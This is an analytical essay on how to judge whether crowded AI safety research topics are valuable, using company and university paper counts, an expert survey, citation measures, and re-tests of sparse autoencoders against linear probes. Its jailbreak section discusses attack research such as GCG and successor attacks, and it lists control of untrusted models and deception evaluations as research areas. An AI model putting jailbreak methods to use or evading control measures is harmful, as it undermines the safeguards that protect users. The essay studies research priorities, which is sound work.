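The study's best-known result is that 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-stakes problems after deployment, such as medical errors, misinformation and persuasion. Strauss and colleagues identified these papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

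| Subject | University papers | Company papers | University papers per company paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Marketing and hiring | 16 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 2.1 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Factual and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |
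| All generative AI papers | 3,578 | 1,527 | 2.3 |

The universities wrote 2.3 papers for every company paper overall, so a higher ratio on a subject means that companies neglect it relative to universities. The ratio was especially high for misinformation and medicine. Companies did relatively more work than universities on factual and coding errors, which customers notice and complain about.

The 4% and 6% are shares of all generative AI papers, not of safety papers. *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), the AI Disclosures Project's own summary of the study, says that the other 96% of companies' "safety" output stops before deployment, but most of that 96% has nothing to do with safety. The study also reports what share of the papers on each subject counts as safety research, from 18% for finance to 94% for copyright. Applying those shares gives about 114 safety papers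 on high-stakes subjects, or roughly 16% of the 693 safety papers from the two groups. This estimate counts a paper twice if it matched two subjects. The share is still small for problems that are already the subject of lawsuits, but it is four times the headline figure.

### A forecast from 2024

In an earlier study, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) looked only at companies and tried to predict what they would neglect. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, their report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, with 31 papers (39%), was about improving human feedback, meaning better ways to train models on people's judgements of their answers. Mechanistic interpretability had 19 (24%), robustness against unusual or hostile inputs had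 10, and evaluations of dangerous abilities had 9.

These are broadly the topics with the most conference papers. Human feedback and robustness together account for 51% of the company papers. The closest group in Silva's conference count, which covers attacks, defences, training and threats, accounts for 60% of safety papers in 2025. Interpretability accounts for 24% of the company papers and a third of the conference papers. This is only a rough comparison, because the conference count covers a later year and a wider range of interpretability work, and includes papers by company researchers.

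To make their forecast, Delaney and colleagues asked whether work on each topic would help a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful. They named three topics that had few papers or none and where they didn't expect these incentives to grow much:

- **Model organisms of misalignment** (1 paper): simple demonstrations of deception or other worrying behaviour, which researchers can use to test safety techniques.
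- **Multi-agent safety** (no papers): the risks that arise when AI systems interact with each other.
- **Safety by design** (2 papers): new kinds of system that are safe by construction, for example because a formal proof guarantees how they will behave.

AI control, which aims to keep a model from doing damage even if it tries to, also had no papers, but Delaney and colleagues left it off this list.

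Strauss and colleagues' data extend the record by eight months and still show almost no company work on agents, alone or in groups, so the forecast for multi-agent safety held at least until March 2025. Leaving control off the list also looks reasonable, since *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind has endorsed control research. Nobody seems to have repeated the count with the same categories, so the forecasts for model organisms and safety by design remain unchecked.

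### What surveyed experts would fund

O'Brien and colleagues ran their survey between December 2024 and March 2025. They divided technical safety research into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers, most of whom had written papers that the team had chosen as examples of each area. Only 53 took part, about one in ten. Of the 43 who gave personal details, roughly half were academics and most of the others worked in industry or for non-profits. Respondents picked the broad categories that matched their expertise and rated the areas within them, so each area received about five assessments on average.

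They gave each area two scores from 1 to 5. Importance is how strongly they agreed that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in damage. Tractability is how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The survey multiplies the two averages to get a "promise" score:

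promise = average importance × average tractability

The tractability question is about additional money, so it comes closer to measuring marginal value than any count of papers does. But the word "measurable" favours areas that already have benchmarks.

The top area was predicting which new abilities will appear as models grow, which scored 21.25 out of a possible 25 (5.00 × 4.25). The next four were evaluations of whether a model could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (20.22), evaluations of deception and persuasion (20.19), monitoring of AI agents (19.70) and evaluations of hacking ability (19.13). The mathematical theory of how neural networks learn finished near the bottom. Some security work scored high on importance but seemed too big for $10 million. For example, controlling access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, averaged 4.75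 for importance and 2.75 for tractability.

O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 areas that received fewer than three ratings on either question, which left 76. This may have removed some of the areas that matter most to this section's question, because a neglected area has few specialists to rate it.

Many of the remaining scores depend on three or four people. Three people rated the importance of the top area, and all of them gave it a 5. If one of them had answered "neutral", the area would have fallen to sixth place. O'Brien and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as one piece of evidence among many.

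### Rankings and paper counts side by side

The table sets the company papers in the 2024 mapping beside the most similar areas in the survey.

| Topic | Company papers (of 80) | Similar survey areas, with rank out of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 31 | Debate between models (32), better ways to learn what people want (43), using weaker models to help train stronger ones (47) |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Validating and applying interpretability methods (13), developmental interpretability (50) |
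| Robustness | 10 | Adversarial training (42), defences against jailbreaks and similar attacks (51) |
| Evaluations of dangerous abilities | 9 | Weapons (2), deception and persuasion (3), hacking (5) |
| Safety by design | 2 | Verifiable and robust architectures (45) |
| Model organisms | 1 | Simplified model organisms (22) |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Evaluation (7), security (8), emergent behaviour (11) |
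| AI control | 0 | Control mechanisms for untrusted models (15) |

The papers and the survey can be compared only roughly. The papers come from three companies and stop in July 2024, whereas the survey began five months later and drew on a wider group. The survey also splits some topics much more finely, and areas within one topic can rank far apart. For instance, one kind of interpretability work ranks 13th and another 50th.

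Even so, a large number of papers clearly doesn't go with a high rank. Human feedback has the most papers but middling ranks, while multi-agent safety has no papers and ranks near the top. This doesn't show that the companies chose badly, because the survey asked about the next $10 million. Human feedback may rank lower because companies had already done much of the best work on it, and multi-agent safety higher because so few people had started.

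This explanation works less well for jailbreaks. Jailbreak defence scored only 3.25 for tractability, which might reflect how much work people had already done. But it also scored 3.75 for importance, and the importance question doesn't mention additional money. The experts who rated it seem to have doubted that solving it would prevent much severe harm. Only four experts rated it, though, and if one of them had scored it a point higher on both questions, it would have risen from 51st to about 37th.

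Decision theory, one of the main branches of agent foundations, scored 3.7 for importance and ranked 53rd. This is slight evidence against the idea that only a lack of career rewards keeps people away. But O'Brien and colleagues asked the surveyed experts about progress within two years, which they acknowledge puts slow research at a disadvantage.

### Why agreement between the groups is weak evidence

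Companies and universities both write a lot about interpretability and alignment training. Their choices are less independent than they look, so this overlap is weaker evidence of value than it would be if the two groups had chosen independently, with different rewards.

Both studies of companies count papers, so they miss the researchers who never publish, whose choices would be the most informative. Delaney and colleagues note that interpretability results are relatively safe to publish, while details of attacks and defences can help an adversary. Interpretability may therefore make up a larger share of a company's papers than of its safety work. They also say the topic suits academics because it yields papers and doesn't require the largest models. Companies may also be publishing less on every topic. Google DeepMind's output of generative AI papers fell steeply between 2023 and 2024,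 and Strauss and colleagues cite a news report that the company was holding research back for competitive reasons.

The groups also share people and ideas. Strauss and colleagues found little joint authorship between companies and universities, but they note that researchers constantly move between the two. They trace alignment and evaluation work to ideas about existential risk that spread through the companies and later into universities through centres at Berkeley and Stanford. A researcher who learned at Berkeley that alignment was the central problem may keep working on it at Anthropic, and their choice of topic would then look like an independent opinion in the data.

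Training could also explain some of the disagreement. Roytburg and Miller matched their 6,442 papers against keywords from AI safety and AI ethics. Only 9.5% matched keywords from both fields, and the rest split almost evenly between the two. If companies hire mostly from AI safety, they will publish little on bias whatever their commercial interests.

Those interests are real, however, and they give companies reasons to study some of the same topics. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique and turned out to make chatbots more helpful, so a company would have reason to work on it even if it did nothing for safety. Delaney and colleagues say that many governments are considering requiring AI decisions to be explainable, which could give companies a reason to study interpretability. They left the values of company staff out of their analysis because they couldn't tell how those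 values affect the choice of topics. Some people join these companies because they worry about catastrophe, and they may choose a topic for that reason alone.

The survey has a different weakness, which is that respondents may have favoured their own work. O'Brien and colleagues recruited people largely because they had written about the areas in question, then asked them to rate the areas they knew best. The answers were anonymous, so nobody can check for this bias. If every specialist added half a point, the ratings would be too optimistic overall, but the ranking would stay roughly the same. Fifty-two of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable, which hints at such inflation. The ranking would be distorted if enthusiasm varied between fields, for example because newcomers to a fashionable area are more hopeful than veterans of an old one.

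### Which patterns would still be informative

A group's choice of topic is stronger evidence that the topic is valuable if the group would rarely choose one of little value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies crowd into 80% of the topics where more work is valuable and 60% of the topics where it isn't, because fashion and product sales attract them to both. Someone who saw a 50% chance that more work on a topic is valuable should raise it only to 57% after learning that companies have crowded into that topic. Now suppose that a company keeps a team on a topic that yields neither papers nor better products, and that this happens with 40% of the valuable topics and 10% of the others. The same person should then raise the chance from 50% to 80%.

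A group's choices are therefore stronger evidence when they go against its own interests. The low scores for jailbreak defence are a modest example, since they came from people who had chosen robustness as a field they knew. High ratings from people who work on something else would be useful for the same reason. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that future surveys ask respondents for their area of expertise, which would help separate people's ratings of their own field from their ratings of other fields.

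Repeating the mapping of company papers could provide a similar test. Delaney and colleagues predicted which topics the companies' incentives would leave neglected, including model organisms and safety by design. If a company has since put many people on either topic, the incentives they listed can't easily explain it, and the more likely reason is that its researchers think the work matters. If the companies still ignore both topics, we learn little, because Delaney and colleagues expected that whether or not the topics are valuable.

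Staff and computing time would be better measures than papers in any such test. Companies know how much of each they give to every topic, though they rarely tell outsiders. Researchers with those records could compare teams before and after a company tightens its rules on publishing. A team that was there for the papers should lose more people, as they leave or change topic, than a team that the company finds useful.

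## What do citations and reuse reveal about a crowded topic?

Citations may help distinguish a crowd that does useful work from one that merely produces papers, since an author who cites a result has at least noticed it, but citation counts also depend on a paper's age. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research output, uses them to compare countries. On its *ai safety* page, American articles from 2019 to 2024 average 48.1 citations, Chinese articles 35.5 and German articles 32.3. The higher American average doesn't necessarily mean that the work is more useful. China's output grew by 365% over those years and America's by 66%, so the typical Chinese article is probably younger and has had less time to collect citations.

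### Why a growing topic looks well cited

Suppose a topic consists of five papers, A to E, written in that order. Each cites all the earlier ones, and none cites or is cited by any paper outside the topic.

| Paper | Citations made | Citations received |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 2 |
| D | 3 | 1 |
| E | 4 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 2 |

Suppose five papers on a topic, A to E, come out one after another, and each cites all the earlier ones. On average, they make 2 citations each and receive 2, because every citation one paper makes is a citation another receives. The average would be 2 whether the papers were brilliant or useless. The differences between their citation counts don't reflect quality either, since A has the most only because it came first. If ten papers followed the same habit, the average would rise to 4.5.

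Real authors don't cite everything, so reference lists limit how far this can go. Growth raises the average in another way. Althouse, West and colleagues (2008), in *Differences in Impact Factor Across Fields and Over Time*, studied the citations that articles receive in the two years after they appear, and wrote the average as a product of four factors:

average citations = α × c × p × v

Here α is the number of articles published this year divided by the number published in the previous two years, c is the number of references in a typical article, p is the share of those references that go to the previous two years, and v is the share of those that the database covers. In 2004, α was 0.537, c was 31.6, p was 0.159 and v was 0.843. Multiplying these factors, none of which measures quality, gives an average of about 2.3 citations.

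α is the number of papers published in a year divided by the number published in the two years before. If a literature grows at a constant rate γ, then α = (1 + γ)²/(2 + γ), which is 0.5 with no growth and 1.33 if output doubles every year. Silva counted 1,282 safety papers in 2025 and 740 in the two years before, so α is 1.73. If safety papers cited only each other and the other factors stayed the same, a recent safety paper would collect about three and a half times as many citations as one in a literature of constant size. Althouse and colleagues found that growth explained less than 5% of the differences in citations between fields. But they studied established journals, whose total output rose by only 28% in eleven years, while the number of safety papers more than doubled in one year.

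Citation counts are also hard to compare across time. According to *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024), the median cited paper of the 1980s received 2 citations in its first five years, compared with 9 for the median cited paper of the 2000s. Longer reference lists contributed to the rise. An old paper on agent foundations may therefore have fewer citations than a new one on jailbreaks for reasons unrelated to either topic.

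### Citations from outside the topic

A topic's papers can receive more citations than they make only if papers on other topics supply the difference. *Comparing journals from different fields of Science and Social Science* (2013) uses this to define an index, the citations a field receives divided by the citations it makes. A field with a value of 1.1 receives 10% more than it makes. *Citation impacts revisited* (2013) also treats the exchange of citations between fields as separate from the other two influences on a field's average citation impact, growth and citing habits.

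The raw average number of citations per paper can hide a large difference in outside use. Two topics might each have 100 papers that average 10 citations from within their own topic. Papers on other topics cite the first group 50 times in total and the second 500 times. The overall averages are 10.5 and 15, which look fairly close even though the second group received ten times as many outside citations.

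Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, searched 36,113 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, for papers that connect topics. Huang sorted the submissions into topics by the similarity of their titles and abstracts, then followed the chains of later citations. About a tenth of the papers qualified as "topic bridges". Citations between topics grew 11.5 times as much after these papers as after others from the same years. Part of that growth follows from the definition, which requires later citations to spread across topics. Still, the method could show whether work on a topic such as sparse autoencoders helps people who study something else.

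A small number of outside citations is weaker evidence against a topic's value than a large number is for it. Roytburg and Miller found that over 80% of collaborations in their data stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. Researchers who never work together may miss each other's useful results, so a topic can be useful to outsiders who have never heard of it.

### Citations that report use

Most citations don't record much influence. Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020), in *Status drives how we cite*, asked 9,380 authors across the sciences about 17,154 references in their own papers. The respondents said that 54% of the references had little or no effect on their research choices. A typical example of minor influence was a sentence added to the discussion.

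Raw citation counts carry some information. A reference with a single citation had a 6% chance of being a major influence on the author who cited it, compared with 16% at 1,000 citations and 21% at 10,000. Fame caused some of this difference. When Teplitskiy and colleagues showed citation counts to a random selection of authors, those who saw that a paper had few citations rated its quality lower than authors who saw no count. A low count can therefore discourage people from reading a paper closely enough to use it.

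Researchers can't ask every author why they cited a paper, so they have trained software to infer the reason from the surrounding sentence. One standard test set, ACL-ARC, contains 1,941 citations from computational linguistics, which people sorted into six categories. Background accounts for 51% of them. Only 19% are for using the cited paper's data or methods, and another 4% are for extending its work, so treating every citation as use would overstate use about fourfold. The other common test set, SciCite, covers more sciences but has only three categories: background, method and comparison of results.

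*Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* (Bezerra and Amancio, 2026) compared giving a general language model instructions and perhaps a few examples with training a smaller model on sentences that people have already labelled. *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?* (Koloveas, Chatzopoulos and colleagues, 2025) tested the first approach on twelve models. *Leveraging GANs for citation intent classification* (Bezerra, Silva and Amancio, 2025) used a version of the second that also learns from unlabelled sentences. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall when a classifier misses citations of a given kind or gives that label to other citations.

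| Method | ACL-ARC (six categories) | SciCite (three categories) |
|---|---|---|
| Best instructed model, Koloveas and colleagues | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Best instructed model, Bezerra and Amancio | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Trained classifier, Bezerra and Amancio | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Trained with unlabelled sentences too, Bezerra and colleagues | 0.82 | 0.89 |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the teams used different test samples. Bezerra and Amancio scored only 92 sentences from ACL-ARC. They also tested modest-sized models that they could run themselves, so today's strongest models may do better. Neither test set was designed for AI safety papers.

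These accuracies are good enough for rough comparisons between topics. Suppose 10% of the citations to one topic are real uses, and 20% of the citations to another. A classifier that catches 80% of real uses and wrongly flags 5% of other citations would label 12.5% and 20% as real uses. The ranking would be correct, but the twofold difference would shrink to 1.6-fold, and more than a third of the uses found in the first topic would be false. The ranking could also be wrong if the classifier's error rates differed between topics.

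The choice of which citations to count can matter as much as how accurately they are classified. When Bezerra and colleagues removed certain kinds of citation from a network of scientific papers, the ranking of the most central papers changed considerably. Within a topic, a citation classified as use may still be a formality, for example when a researcher runs an old method only because reviewers expect the comparison.

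### Concentration and lasting use

If later researchers keep returning to a few papers and ignore the rest, those few probably contain most of what people need. The fading topic would show this pattern, with its early papers still in use and many others unused. But a paper can also attract citations because it already has many, as the experiment with citation counts suggests.

AI writing tools may concentrate citations further. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), language models saw 30 papers at a time and could cite at most 10 of them. Eleven models from three organisations preferred largely the same papers, even when the abstracts had no names, and some papers went uncited after dozens of chances. Experts who did the same task showed no comparable pattern. As more authors let models suggest references, concentrated citations will be weaker evidence of what researchers found useful.

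How long people keep using a paper is harder to fake, though the field's growth distorts this measure too. Silva's data contain 900 safety papers from 2020 to 2024, of which 580 are from 2024. An author in 2025 who picked references from this set at random would take about 64% from 2024 and only 18% from 2023. Older papers will therefore tend to get a smaller share of citations even if nobody thinks less of them, and it is unusual for one to stay well above the share that random picking would give it.

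### How much credit goes to being first?

The ideal test of citations would give two teams the same discovery and compare the credit their papers received. Hill and Stein (2025) came close to this in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, using the protein archive and the definition of a race from their study of rushed work. Structures in the archive stay hidden until about the time of publication, so the losing team can't have copied the winner's. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017.

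Winning papers averaged 29 citations in their first five years, and losing papers received 21% fewer. The winner therefore got 56% of the citations and the loser 44%, a much more even split than the winner-takes-all contest economists often assume. Most of the difference came from editors' decisions about which papers to publish. When both papers reached a ranked journal, the loser received 16% fewer citations, but only 4% fewer after adjusting for the journal each appeared in.

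Reputation mattered more than winning. Hill and Stein estimated each team's reputation from its past record and its university, then compared the shares.

| Race | Winner's share of the two papers' citations |
|---|---|
| Teams of similar reputation | 55% |
| A well-known team beats a lesser-known one | 65% |
| A lesser-known team beats a well-known one | 46% |

If the two effects add together, being first adds about 5.5 percentage points to an even split, and being the better-known team adds about 9.5. This closely matches the races between similar teams, where the winner gained 5 points. Hill and Stein found almost no difference in quality between the competing structures on the two measures they checked, so better work probably doesn't explain these gains.

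In structural biology, the second paper on a structure mostly confirms the first, yet it receives 44% of the two papers' citations. In the entry model, its private reward is nearly as large as the first paper's, but its marginal value is probably much smaller unless confirmation is worth a great deal. Structural biologists underestimated this reward in a survey, expecting the second paper to receive 59% fewer citations than the first, almost three times the actual difference.

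Some followers add something new. Teams that learned before finishing that they had been beaten took 1.4 years longer than other losing teams, solved more protein structures per paper, and wrote more often about what the protein does. A late paper in a crowded topic may therefore be worth more if its authors had time to change course.

These effects are small compared with the tenfold or hundredfold differences in citations between many papers, so priority and reputation can't fully explain those differences. But because of these effects, a gap of 20 or 30% is poor evidence that one paper is better than another. A similar study of AI safety would be difficult because researchers post preprints as soon as they finish, and two teams rarely work on a question as precise as the shape of one protein.

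### Do company papers earn their citations?

A 2026 analysis looked at citations within AI safety, using 521 papers and blog posts from three editions of the *Shallow review*. It mainly examined whether safety research needs frontier models, the most capable ones available at the time. A language model read each contribution and scored how far the central result depended on such models, giving a usable score for 477. The analysis counted a paper as highly cited if it was in the top quarter for citations per year, which meant at least 45.8.

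| | All contributions | Highly cited |
|---|---|---|
| Needed no model, or only a less capable one | 64% | 45% |
| More capable models strengthened the result | 33% | 48% |
| Needed a frontier model | 3% | 7% |
| Involved a frontier AI company | 36% | 52% |

Based on the last row, about 30% of the company-affiliated papers were highly cited, compared with 16% of the others. Does this show that company research is more valuable?

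People who work with the newest systems may notice problems earlier, and results on strong models are more likely to apply to the systems that matter. Better access may also help explain which papers are highly cited, but privileged access to secret models explains little, because fewer than 2% of the papers relied only on a company's internal models. Breadth of testing seems more important. Papers that used only openly downloadable models made up 26% of all papers but 13% of the highly cited group, while those that tested both open and closed models made up 64% of all papers and 72% of the highly cited group. Outsiders can pay to use many closed models, so money may matter more here than working for an AI company.

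Prestige could account for much of the rest. In the protein races between unequal teams, the better-known team received roughly one and a half times as many citations as its rival for the same discovery. If AI companies have a similar advantage, many of their papers would cross the 45.8 line for that reason alone. The pattern extends beyond safety. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and colleagues (2025) examined 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of papers with company funding were highly cited, against 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. Company-funded papers also cited each other disproportionately, but only by about 2%, so preferential citation within the group can't explain a gap that large.

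The mix of topics also complicates the comparison. Evaluations and benchmarks depended most on capable models, and researchers usually cite the benchmarks they run. All 43 papers on theory and agent foundations fell into the table's first row, and few later papers exist to cite them. The drop from 64% to 45% could therefore partly reflect how many people work on each topic. Comparing papers within a topic would remove much of this effect.

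The scores are also uncertain. The analyst checked ten papers by hand and agreed with the scoring model on only five. The other five scores differed by one step, mostly because the scoring model gave more weight to capable models than the analyst did. This affects the boundary between the first two rows. Another 112 contributions had no citation count. The company figures don't depend on these scores, but prestige, money and topic all push them in the same direction, so they are weak evidence that companies produce more valuable research.

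### Jailbreaks, where old attacks stay in use

The difference between writing papers and using them is clearer in jailbreak research. In a 2025 essay for ICLR Blogposts, the AI security researcher Javier Rando compares the field to ImageNet, an image-recognition test on which research groups competed for years. He argues that most new jailbreak papers raise success rates only slightly and no longer help explain why models fail. The typical paper varies an attack that already works and reports a gain of about 5% on the same models.

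Researchers who test how well a model resists attack still run the original version of GCG, an early automated method, rather than its slightly improved successors. Citation counts could easily miss this because each new attack paper cites the previous ones for comparison, so the successors look well cited for the same reason as papers A to D in the closed group. If we instead counted uses by people who build defences, most would be uses of GCG. On Rando's account, the newer attack papers therefore resemble the late papers in the fading topic.

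Researchers may instead keep using GCG because earlier defences were tested against it and they want comparable results, or because it is well known. A successor could then be better and still go unused. One way to find out would be to test the same defences with both GCG and the newer attack. If the newer attack exposes failures that GCG misses, or changes which defence looks strongest, it adds something whether or not people have adopted it. Rando also relies on wide reading and gives no count. A count could come from sampling defence papers and recording which attacks each one used.

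Small gains may not be real. If an attack succeeds 60% of the time, its measured rate on 100 test requests will typically be off by about 5 percentage points by chance. The software that judges whether an answer is harmful adds more errors. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) warns that two such programs can produce the same overall success rate while disagreeing about individual answers. It recommends treating differences between attacks as merely descriptive unless researchers report how much results vary across repeated complete runs.

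Rando still considers some jailbreak work worth publishing, namely attacks that defeat a defence with a serious claim to be robust and work on new kinds of system, such as agents or models that also take images. The marginal value of jailbreak papers therefore varies a lot from one to another.

The essay also records three replies from colleagues. One is that authors judge their own impact badly, since most believe their paper is the one worth writing, so reviewers should share the job. Rando agrees that this is a problem, and suggests talking to outside colleagues while a project is still an idea. Reviewers may not judge impact much better. Huang measured how far each ICLR submission turned later research in a new direction, and found practically no correlation with its review scores. Accepted and rejected papers did equally well on average. The measure left out many rejected papers that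 never appeared as preprints, which probably makes the rejected group look better than it was, and changing the direction of research isn't the same as improving it. Still, the result gives little reason to expect reviewers to pick out the jailbreak papers that matter.

Other colleagues defend incremental work because it brings people into the field and builds knowledge that may later lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely accepts this, but would prefer people to learn on more promising problems where possible, because their work there might change more. This argument is about marginal value, so the colleagues' defense still holds for anyone who has no better problem available. Citations can't be used to measure how much such training is worth.

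The last reply is that the research may be working, since real systems have become harder to jailbreak. Rando agrees that they have, but credits most of the improvement to the systems' complexity and secrecy. A company can surround its model with several other components, and outsiders can't see how they fit together. That protects users from many present risks, but every system has failed against some attack, and the secrecy makes it harder for researchers to measure progress on the underlying problem. Neither side can tell from citations alone how much of the improvement came from published attacks, because a company may have learned from a paper it never cites. Finding out would require tracing the work behind a particular safeguard.

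## Do the methods a crowd has developed beat simpler ones in fair tests?

A more direct way to judge a crowded topic is to re-test its methods against a simple baseline on a useful task, putting equal effort into both. If years of papers have produced no gain over the baseline, most of them added little on that task. They may have added more on other tasks, so a single test can be evidence against a method but doesn't settle the value of the topic.

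Equal effort matters because a researcher can produce an apparent gain just by tuning one method more than the other. Suppose two methods are equally good, with a true score of 0.80, and chance moves each measured score by about 0.02. Someone who tries 20 settings of the new method and reports the best can expect a score of about 0.84, compared with 0.80 for a baseline run once. The gain would disappear if they also tried 20 settings of the baseline.

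Sparse autoencoders are a good test case because many people have worked on them and several teams have since compared them with baselines.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers represents what it has read so far as a long list of numbers, called an activation. The individual numbers are hard to interpret, because the same one may be high for several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the model represents more concepts than it has numbers. Each concept gets its own pattern across the whole list, and an activation is the sum of the few patterns that apply to the text:

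x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

Here x is the activation, each f is the pattern for one concept, and each a is that concept's strength, which is nearly always zero.

An SAE tries to recover these patterns. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard design, which has two parts. The encoder multiplies the activation by a table of learned weights, adds a learned constant, and sets low results to zero. This gives a list of feature strengths, z. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's learned pattern and adds up the results to rebuild the activation as x̂. Training adjusts both parts to minimise

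‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the total strength of the features, weighted by λ. A higher λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse. Some designs drop the second term and keep only the k strongest features.

In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the SAEs converted each activation, a list of 2,304 numbers, into 73,728 features, of which roughly 80 to 320 were active at a time. The features have no preassigned meanings, so researchers collect the texts that activate a feature most strongly and ask a language model what those texts have in common.

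### Cheap to train, hard to check

Korznikov and colleagues trained each SAE on a single graphics processor in about 12 hours. Many researchers don't need to train their own, because other teams have released large collections of trained SAEs, and the public website Neuronpedia has descriptions of their features. In the entry model's terms, the fixed cost of joining the topic was low.

Judging an SAE was harder, because nobody knows a language model's true features. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) says that most earlier papers relied on substitute measures such as reconstruction error. A new design could count as progress if it reconstructed activations more accurately with the same number of active features. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested eight designs that appeared between October 2023 and December 2024 on practical tasks. The newer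 ones did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) summarises earlier findings that as SAEs get larger, they reconstruct activations more accurately, but their performance on practical tasks often levels off or gets worse.

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test that did not use these substitutes. They wanted to detect whether a user's request was harmful, including when the user had added a jailbreak. Their baseline was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds up the results. A high total means the probe classifies the request as harmful. The researchers fit the weights to labelled examples, which takes very little compute.

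The team trained its classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. The second set had jailbreaks that were missing from the first, along with harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The team expected SAEs to do well here. A classifier that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data, and so should work better on unfamiliar prompts.

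The linear probe generalized better instead. The team scored each classifier by its AUC, the chance that it rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Classifiers with about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

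The SAEs had lost useful information, which was part of the problem. The team trained linear probes on the activations rebuilt by the SAEs instead of the originals. The score fell by about 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar ones, so a test on familiar prompts alone would have barely shown the loss.

The test disadvantaged SAEs in two ways. Because the baseline scored 0.999, the test could show that SAEs were worse but left almost no room to show that they were better. The team had also used SAEs to clean the data before training the probes. An SAE feature for question marks revealed that only the harmless examples contained questions, and the team corrected this. Otherwise, the probes might have learned to rely on question marks and then failed on new prompts.

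Smith and colleagues decided to put less work into improving SAEs and to explore other approaches. They based this decision on the harmful-request test, on failures that other groups had reported on other tasks, and on their view that the few successes were rather narrow. They speculated that interpretability researchers as a whole had put too much effort into SAEs, though they still expected SAEs to be useful for some purposes. Their conclusion is more credible because it went against their own past work, which included releasing one of the main public collections of SAEs.

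### A test on 113 tasks

One of those other groups, Kantamneni and colleagues, collected 113 tasks with yes-or-no answers, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on a front page. They used activations from Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main results on a Llama model from Meta.

Their main comparison comes close to measuring marginal value. They imagined a practitioner who tries ten settings of each of five standard kinds of classifier and picks whichever does best on a validation set, which is data held back for that choice. They then added SAE classifiers to the options and checked whether the practitioner's pick did better on fresh data. For wrong labels and changed prompts, where the validation set would be misleading, they compared one SAE classifier directly with logistic regression, a standard linear probe.

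| Condition | What the researchers varied | Effect of using SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing: balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples | Slightly worse |
| Scarce data | From 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain |
| Unbalanced classes | One answer made up 5% to 95% of the examples | No meaningful gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half the training labels flipped | No meaningful gain |
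| Changed prompts | Translations, altered names and similar changes, on 8 datasets | Often worse |

An SAE can fail when the prompts change. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. Its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations of the prompts because it responded to the English words rather than to the idea.

Kantamneni and colleagues also examined why researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAEs. The Anthropic team had used a single dataset, and its classifiers used every word of the prompt rather than only the last. Kantamneni and colleagues' SAEs beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets when they used only the last word. Letting them use every word, on 60 of the datasets, raised this to 19.6%. The researchers then built a better baseline that could also use every word, and the figure fell to 8.7%, which means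 more than half of the apparent wins had come from a weak baseline.

The two negative results are not fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. But *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate study by Wu and colleagues that reached a similar conclusion. In tests on 500 concepts, four simpler methods detected the concepts better than an SAE did. Wu and colleagues also tried steering, which means changing a model's activations so that it talks about a chosen subject. Asking the model to mention the subject worked better than strengthening an SAE feature.

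### Can the usual measures tell a good SAE from a bad one?

In these tests, SAEs lost on particular tasks. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs find the right features. They made artificial activations by adding together known patterns, so that they could check the SAEs' features against them. Each activation had 100 numbers and combined about 20 of 3,200 patterns. Some patterns were common and most were rare, as seems to be the case in real models.

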